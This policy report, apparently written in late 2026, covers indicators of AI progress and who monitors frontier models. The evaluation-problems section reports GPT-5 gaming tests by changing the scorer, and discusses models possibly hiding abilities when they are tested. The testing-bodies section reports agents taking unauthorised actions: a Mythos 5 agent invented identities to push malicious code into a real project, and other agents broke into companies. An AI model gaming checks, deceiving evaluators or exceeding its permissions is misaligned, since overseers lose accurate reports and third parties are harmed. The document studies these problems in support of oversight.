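A government that chooses its warning signs in advance needs indicators, which are quantities or events that people track to learn about the direction or speed of AI progress. A good indicator changes or occurs before the event it warns of, is hard to game, and is relevant to a decision that somebody has to make.

The ratings of chess programs met the first two conditions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Russell and Norvig plotted the best programs' ratings from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The ratings had already risen for thirty years when they made the prediction, and a program could raise its rating only by winning games. But no government decision depended on chess.

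### Milestones that unlock others

Cremer and Whittlestone start from an event, such as the arrival of HLMI, and work back to the signs that should come before it. Their method has three steps.

1. Ask experts for milestones. It is best to ask people about what they know, so the organisers might ask machine-learning researchers where their everyday methods fall short, and psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone for AI to reach.
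2. Draw a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The experts can draw their own graphs and merge them through discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. Pick the canaries. These are milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

To illustrate the method, they used 25 interviews that Cremer had conducted with experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. They set a lower standard for HLMI than the surveys do, requiring only the performance of an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks need. They drew the arrows themselves, so the graph shows their own hypotheses and not a consensus among the experts. It suggested three canaries:

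- Variable binding is the ability to attach symbols to abstract representations and reuse them, as algebra uses *x* for any number. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory, among other things.
- Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and update it. They expected it to unlock continual learning, and also planning where a long time passes between an action and its reward.
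- Positing unobservables means reasoning about things that the data do not show directly, such as another person's intentions. They expected this to help with reasoning about causes.

In hindsight, flexible memory looks like the best ability to watch. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in 2025, and Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning as a missing ability in 2026. Cremer and Whittlestone's graph implied that the two would be missing together. In the graph, an agent also needs flexible memory to carry out long plans, but developers have found a way around this. AI agents now complete many software tasks that take a person most of a day, partly by writing notes and rereading them.

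Variable binding was less useful as a warning. AI systems have mastered grammar and a great deal of mathematics, so if the graph is right, they must have learned to bind variables some time ago. Nobody raised an alarm, because there is no agreed test for whether a neural network can do it. There is no agreed test for positing unobservables either. A milestone needs such a test before it can serve as a canary, and the people drawing the graph should look for ways AI could reach the later milestones without passing that one first.

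Cremer and Whittlestone expect their graph to need revision. They would rather follow a few canaries that turn out not to matter than miss one that does. They also warn that a good map of the route to HLMI could help people who want to reach it sooner. Progress could also be very rapid once a canary is reached, they warn, leaving little time to respond.

### How long a task AI can do

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task an AI agent can complete. There is already a test for this estimate.

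METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. If several people succeed at a task, it takes the geometric mean of their times. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the equation, which is equivalent to

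odds of success = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. Suppose that *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is roughly what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent would then have about an 82 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour one.

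Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task, because results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

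In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated its estimates. These are some of the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
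| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The horizon's doubling time depends on which years you include. According to METR, the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. To get from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, it would have to double almost four times. That would take 11 months at the fastest of these rates and about two years at the slowest. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only seven hours, the 11-month forecast would lengthen by about two months. The choice of trend therefore affects the forecast more than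 an error of several hours in the latest measurement.

Errors in the estimated task lengths are likely. METR found that four out of five timed attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length, so the times are noisy. METR has also probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. Real people were timed on only five of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more.

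Better results can also lower the measured horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

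METR thinks most reasonable changes to the calculation would give answers within its very wide confidence intervals. The choice of tasks matters more. Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and a person who already knows the project would often finish much faster than the newcomers METR times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and general computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar trends but widely different horizons.

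The time horizon is still one of the better indicators, because it rose for years before agents could do a day's work and because it bears on how much work people can safely leave to unsupervised agents. Its main weakness now is that the tasks used to measure it are too easy for the best models.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. If some models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results can be used to work out which one is harder and put every model's results on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model can therefore get a score without taking every benchmark. The index can also continue after a benchmark becomes too easy, as long as some models have taken both that benchmark and harder ones.

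Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with an interval from about 152 to 158. It also found that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as it had in the previous two years. The faster growth began roughly when companies started putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, possibly because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low.

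Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a fixed unit. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature, but a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for judging whether progress is speeding up, because a different scale could give a different answer. It matters much less for judging which of two models is better. Time horizons use familiar units, but going from one hour to two may still be easier or harder than going from ten to twenty.

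### AI that does AI research

Sarma and colleagues think the indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI makes the research much faster, the other indicators may soon rise faster too, and this could happen inside a company well before it releases anything.

The simplest way to measure how much AI helps researchers is to ask them, but people judge this badly. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic used in a report on the risks of its models provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had worded the questions.

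Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the companies divide their computing power. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of metrics in 2026, including how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight.

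AI may do a large share of research work while speeding up the research much less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for waiting while models train. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so it is only about twice as fast. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of AI work for each day of human work is therefore compatible with a much smaller speedup. Research may also be getting harder, in which case a company might need more automation just to maintain its old pace.

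To measure the acceleration, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to more open-ended work.

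Evaluators can also test whether AI can do a researcher's job, for example by asking it to invent a training method. Two leading models did worse than people at this task in October 2026. A model that fails such a test can still speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas, so both measures are worth following. If a model matched a new human method unaided, that would be a sign that people's ideas no longer limited the pace of research.

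A company can also set a threshold in advance, but people may disagree about whether its models have crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

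### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, was for years among the most convenient indicators of AI progress. It rose along with capability, and outsiders could estimate it from the chips a company bought. Because a company has to buy the chips before it can train the model, the indicator also rises before capability does.

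Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives reasons to rely less on training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that surpassed all earlier models, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

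This matters for policy because California's law on frontier AI covers models based on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A regulator who looked only at models above that threshold would have missed some of the year's most capable ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the news very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

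A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, which many more organisations could afford.

Computing power is still worth following. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it to try out ideas as well as to train the final model. But a company's total computing power may now be more informative than the size of its largest training run.

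OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on development, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. For example, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored below o1, at 137. Companies can also change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. And if they agreed to limit how low the loss could go, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous.

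### How measurements go wrong

The most familiar problem is saturation. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become too easy for the best models within two years. More capable models require harder tests, which are more expensive. To time people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay several people for a month each to get a reliable average.

Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the questions or answers in training. Even when it hasn't, its developer may have had unusual access to them. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This made the score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, questions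 that a computer generates during the test, and private questions under strict control.

Some models cheat on evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating many times during an evaluation. An agent might, for example, change the program that scores its work instead of solving the problem. METR has people review suspicious attempts, because successful cheating would otherwise count as ability and lengthen the model's time horizon.

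Other problems make AI look less capable than it is. METR warns that its list of time horizons is incomplete even for public models. A single evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated the page. The list also excludes the stronger models that companies have not released. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and horizons double every three months, the internal model's horizon is four times as long as the public model's.

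A model that recognises that it is being tested can cause a similar error by hiding a dangerous ability or behaving better than it otherwise would. METR looked for this by having an AI review GPT-5's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This check works only while models write down what they are really doing.

Some of these errors inflate scores and others depress them, so a safety margin in one direction cannot correct for all of them. Open Philanthropy warned that tests of AI capabilities were not on track for the role people expected them to play. Companies and governments had begun to make commitments that would take effect when a model reached a certain level of ability, and these commitments work only if the tests can detect that level.

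### RAND's five areas

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators at once because each has weaknesses. They list five areas to watch, most of which relate to a question forecasters disagree about. The table shows how they described each area in early 2026 and what has changed since.

| Area | What to follow | Status in early 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Tests that memorised knowledge does not help with | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Overtaken: the best models score above 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath's hardest tier |
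| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in new ideas | Large reported gains in productivity, but people direct the research | Partly overtaken: AI does some tasks that take researchers days, but people still set priorities |
| Economic value | Productivity, and how deeply companies use AI | Gains for some workers, but none visible in national statistics | No agreed effect on the economy as a whole |
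| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still help | Largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Harder to interpret, since some leading models used less computing power than outsiders thought |
| Abilities that affect national security | Tests of hacking, biological and autonomous abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Overtaken for hacking: AI agents have broken into real companies without instructions to do so |

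The entry on reasoning was partly out of date from the start. Elsewhere in the report, Sarma and colleagues say that a Google model had already scored about 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by February. The entry on security was out of date within months. Both examples support their advice that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI might arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest monitoring more like that in quantitative finance, where analysts follow many signals and update their estimates as soon as new data arrive.

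The economic figures are less urgent to watch. They are a poor warning of human-level AI, because they will probably change only after companies have started using it widely. But employment figures are more useful than a time horizon to a government deciding when to expand unemployment benefits, because it needs to know whether people are losing their jobs.

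## Who should do the monitoring, and with what access

Anyone can run a benchmark on a public model. But an outsider needs a company's cooperation or a legal right of access to test a model before its release, or to find out how much of the company's research is done by AI.

### A proposal from 2021

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI. Officials would continually test systems already in use for problems such as bias and unreliability. They would also track signs of what was coming, including which research fields were growing, how benchmark scores were changing, how much computing power the largest projects used, and how mature AI was in areas such as medical diagnosis and hacking.

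Whittlestone and Clark modeled their proposal partly on a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which examined more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some groups. NIST ran that test as an occasional audit, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results, partly because companies keep updating their systems.

They accepted that governments would hire outsiders for some of the work, but thought officials should set the goals and keep the core data. This would keep measurement close to policymakers, let the staff advise other departments, and let governments reuse their tools for new questions. The obvious risk was creating a measurement body that nobody in government listened to, so they suggested small pilot projects, each tied to a decision somebody had to make. A government might hold a competition to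 find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, count the AI systems doing particular kinds of job, keep a national record of harm caused by AI, or track who controls the talent, data and computing power.

NIST has since started a similar programme, which grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments examine what any customer could buy, and not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. Customer access is no longer enough to follow the most advanced AI, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

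### How their predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not adopt the idea. Some governments have done so, at least partly, since 2023, so events since then are not a clean test of the predictions.

They predicted that companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release harmful technology, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Such harm occurred around the start of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, and regulators reacted after the images had spread. But better measurement would probably not have prevented this, since people already knew that image generators could do it. Governments needed rules and a willingness to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's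 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), counts a ban on making such images among the government's achievements.

The second prediction was that companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and that surprised policymakers would pass hurried and imprecise laws. Policymakers have been surprised, and according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the pace of progress surprised even Britain's official AI testers. But legislatures have mostly been slow. By December 2026 neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a general law on the most advanced AI.

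The White House made the hurried decisions. In June 2026 the United States imposed export restrictions that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later lifted the restrictions. By July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

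Whittlestone and Clark predicted that privately funded measurement schemes would fill the gap and serve narrow commercial interests. Private groups have filled much of it, and METR and Epoch AI now produce some of the most widely used figures. The commercial bias they predicted is harder to find, since METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations and has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark, which gave the company access to most of the problems, is closer to what they feared.

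Clark worked for Anthropic when the paper came out, so the proposal itself came partly from a company that governments would need to watch.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, is the nearest thing to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. It is part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It isn't a regulator. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to MLex (2025).

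A test the AI Security Institute published in December 2026 shows why it helps to keep testing. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that people or AI agents can attack without harming anyone. That range imitated a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both newer models in the title solved it in every completed run.

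GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, its twelfth having stopped because of an infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Its 12 successes are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 75 per cent success rate would get 12 out of 12 only about 3 per cent of the time.

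The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, so the public versions would behave differently. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than planned. Nobody was defending the network, and an alert security team might have stopped them. Still, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had passed a security review, unlike the networks of many real companies.

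If the institute had tested only the two newer models, nobody could have told whether they were very capable or the range was too easy. Sol's failures make it much less likely that the range was too easy. Without the April result, it would have been hard to see how quickly the models were improving.

The institute has also corrected its estimates through repeated testing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models soon moved ahead of the earlier trend as well.

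The AI Security Institute also found that two recent open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the new gap also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in about September 2026, models with similar abilities could be free to download between January and April 2027. A government that learns of a dangerous ability from a pre-release test may therefore have only about half a year before anybody can use it without safeguards.

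### What the institute cannot do

Good tests are expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's finding that a model can look less capable when testers give it less computing power. A poorly funded agency could therefore give false reassurance.

Tests can also do harm. Over four days in July 2026, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)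 describes how it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

The most serious gap is that companies do not have to let the institute test anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on their goodwill. That goodwill proved unreliable on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, though it had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

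Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reversed the decision in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports.

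The interruption lasted 17 days. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a single evaluation, so a delay that long could use up all the testing time before a release.

### The American bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Some of NIST's newest pages call it CAISSI and use "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

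CAISI also tests models through voluntary agreements. NIST (2026) says that companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, that some testing can happen in classified settings, and that specialists from across the government can take part. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has also assessed Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, which it can do without permission because anyone can download them.

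Besides measurement, its mandate from NIST includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and making sure that the United States dominates international standards. An agency with those duties might hesitate to publish a finding that foreign regulators could use against an American company. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell because they can't see the classified work.

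The rules for testing are not public either. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework for these tests. But it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

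The government has good reason to keep its test questions private, but it seems to have less reason to keep the public from knowing which risks it tests for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Neither CAISI nor the British institute is specifically responsible for assessing when human-level AI might arrive, but Congress gave the Pentagon a version of that job. The defence act for 2026 required it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI, study what rival countries are doing, and propose how the military should adopt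 and control systems more advanced than today's.

The act gives the committee no right of its own to examine companies' unreleased models, so it has to rely on what the Pentagon can buy, what other agencies share and what companies choose to show it. It also has a military remit, which leaves out jobs, public services and most of the economy. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and expires at the end of that year, which on most forecasts is before the AI it studies will arrive.

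### What companies have to disclose

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to disclose some information.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
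| Published | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new model covered | Much the same as California |
| For the authorities | Notice of each model covered, technical documents on request, and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Safety incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

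The European law gives regulators the most access. If a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or if the EU's scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, the European Commission can demand access to the model itself, including its source code. The European law also covers more models than California's because its threshold is lower. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold. But the European duties mainly concern models that companies put on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far those duties apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

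An academic who wants to know how close a company is to automating its AI research can read the company's safety framework and its reports on released models, but can't test its best internal model or see how it divides its computing power. California receives summaries of the risks from internal models, normally every three months, but exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

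The academic may not hear about near misses either, since the American laws did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because the company chose to give it access to internal data.

### International bodies

No international body has the power to test AI models. The ones that exist mostly summarise what others have found.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chairs it, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The full report comes out about once a year, but it added two shorter updates in late 2025 because the subject was moving too fast for an annual edition.

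The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The summary does not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

People often compare these bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also reviews research instead of doing its own. But climate scientists in many countries can measure the temperature for themselves, whereas a few companies hold the most advanced AI models. A panel on AI can't be more up to date than the evidence those companies and their testers release. It can still help governments that have no testers of their own, and countries find it harder to dismiss its findings as American or Chinese propaganda.

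In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposes that countries go further and agree on principles, through a "Manchester Compact" for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would be the most useful part for monitoring. Ten other countries already have organisations similar to the British institute, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so some of the people who could carry out the checks are in place.

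American support for a compact is doubtful. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions reports that the White House had warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Since most of the leading companies are American, a compact without the United States would leave out the most important models.

### Should access be compulsory?

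Voluntary access has advantages. A cooperative company can send a model with its safeguards removed, help testers get its best performance, and change the arrangement when the technology changes. A company under a legal order might supply only what the law lists and dispute everything else. Such a law would also be difficult to write. eWeek notes that lawmakers would have to decide whether tests cover only the basic model or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and permissions.

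But a voluntary system can miss careless companies, which have the least reason to volunteer and may need testing most. It also puts a company that waits for its test results at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. Access can also stop for reasons unrelated to safety, as the British institute discovered.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. Microsoft, which sells AI itself, has an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong. The rule would apply only at what Microsoft calls the "true frontier", where the strongest models currently come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

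Anthropic's proposals met more hostility. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already under discussion. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

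The burden of proof matters because evidence about AI risks is often incomplete. A test might show that a model can break into a hardened network but not that anyone is about to use it that way. Under the leaked bill, a court might well let the company release such a model. Anthropic could answer that a government able to block products on suspicion would abuse the power, perhaps to punish a company it disliked. That worry is plausible after a year in which the White House decided who could use particular models.

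Much of this dispute is about the power to block a model, which is a form of restriction. A government could monitor models through a right to examine them, without having the power to block them. This right would place little extra burden on the leading companies, since they already allow most of these tests.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the AI Security Institute to Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but those laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison leaves out the inspectors' right, under the 1833 act, to enter a factory without the owner's permission. The institute has no such right over AI companies, though Narayan has not ruled out legislation.

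A British law would help if a company refused access for its own reasons, but might not if the US government told the company not to cooperate. Britain could then threaten to keep the model out of its market, but would have to decide whether it was willing to do without the model.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Even a legal right of access would not make evaluators independent. Evaluators who expect to need a company's help later have a reason to soften their criticism of it, and those the company pays have a stronger reason.

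In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. These auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories went on to pollute less.

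The same remedy could work for AI, although AI evaluation is harder than measuring smoke and a professional evaluator may care more about the truth than those auditors did. AI companies could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign the evaluators, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Under a system without licences, like the one in Anthropic's leaked bill, the danger would be greatest if companies could also choose and pay their own evaluators.

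Government testers do not need the companies' money, but they need staff who understand the technology. Many of the people who know how to test these systems learned by building them, so hiring from the industry is hard to avoid. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Rules on shareholdings and on returning to the industry would reduce the conflict of interest without excluding these experts.

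Companies can also influence the tests. Microsoft wants governments to build on the industry's existing standards and involve industry experts from the start, with governments making the final decisions. That would save time, but Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that if governments left the measures to industry, companies could "mark their own work". A public agency can use a company's test and add some of its own, as the British institute did when it built Zero Energy.

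## What to prepare, and what should trigger action

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that two models could break into a hardened network. Nobody had agreed beforehand what to do if they could. Monitoring leads to action only if someone decides what to do about the results, and that decision is easier to make before the results arrive.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried to settle the matter in advance with if-then commitments. A complete one has four parts:

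1. A capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
2. A test for whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. A safeguard that the company must have by then, such as strong protection against theft of the model.
4. A pause in training or release if the safeguard isn't ready.

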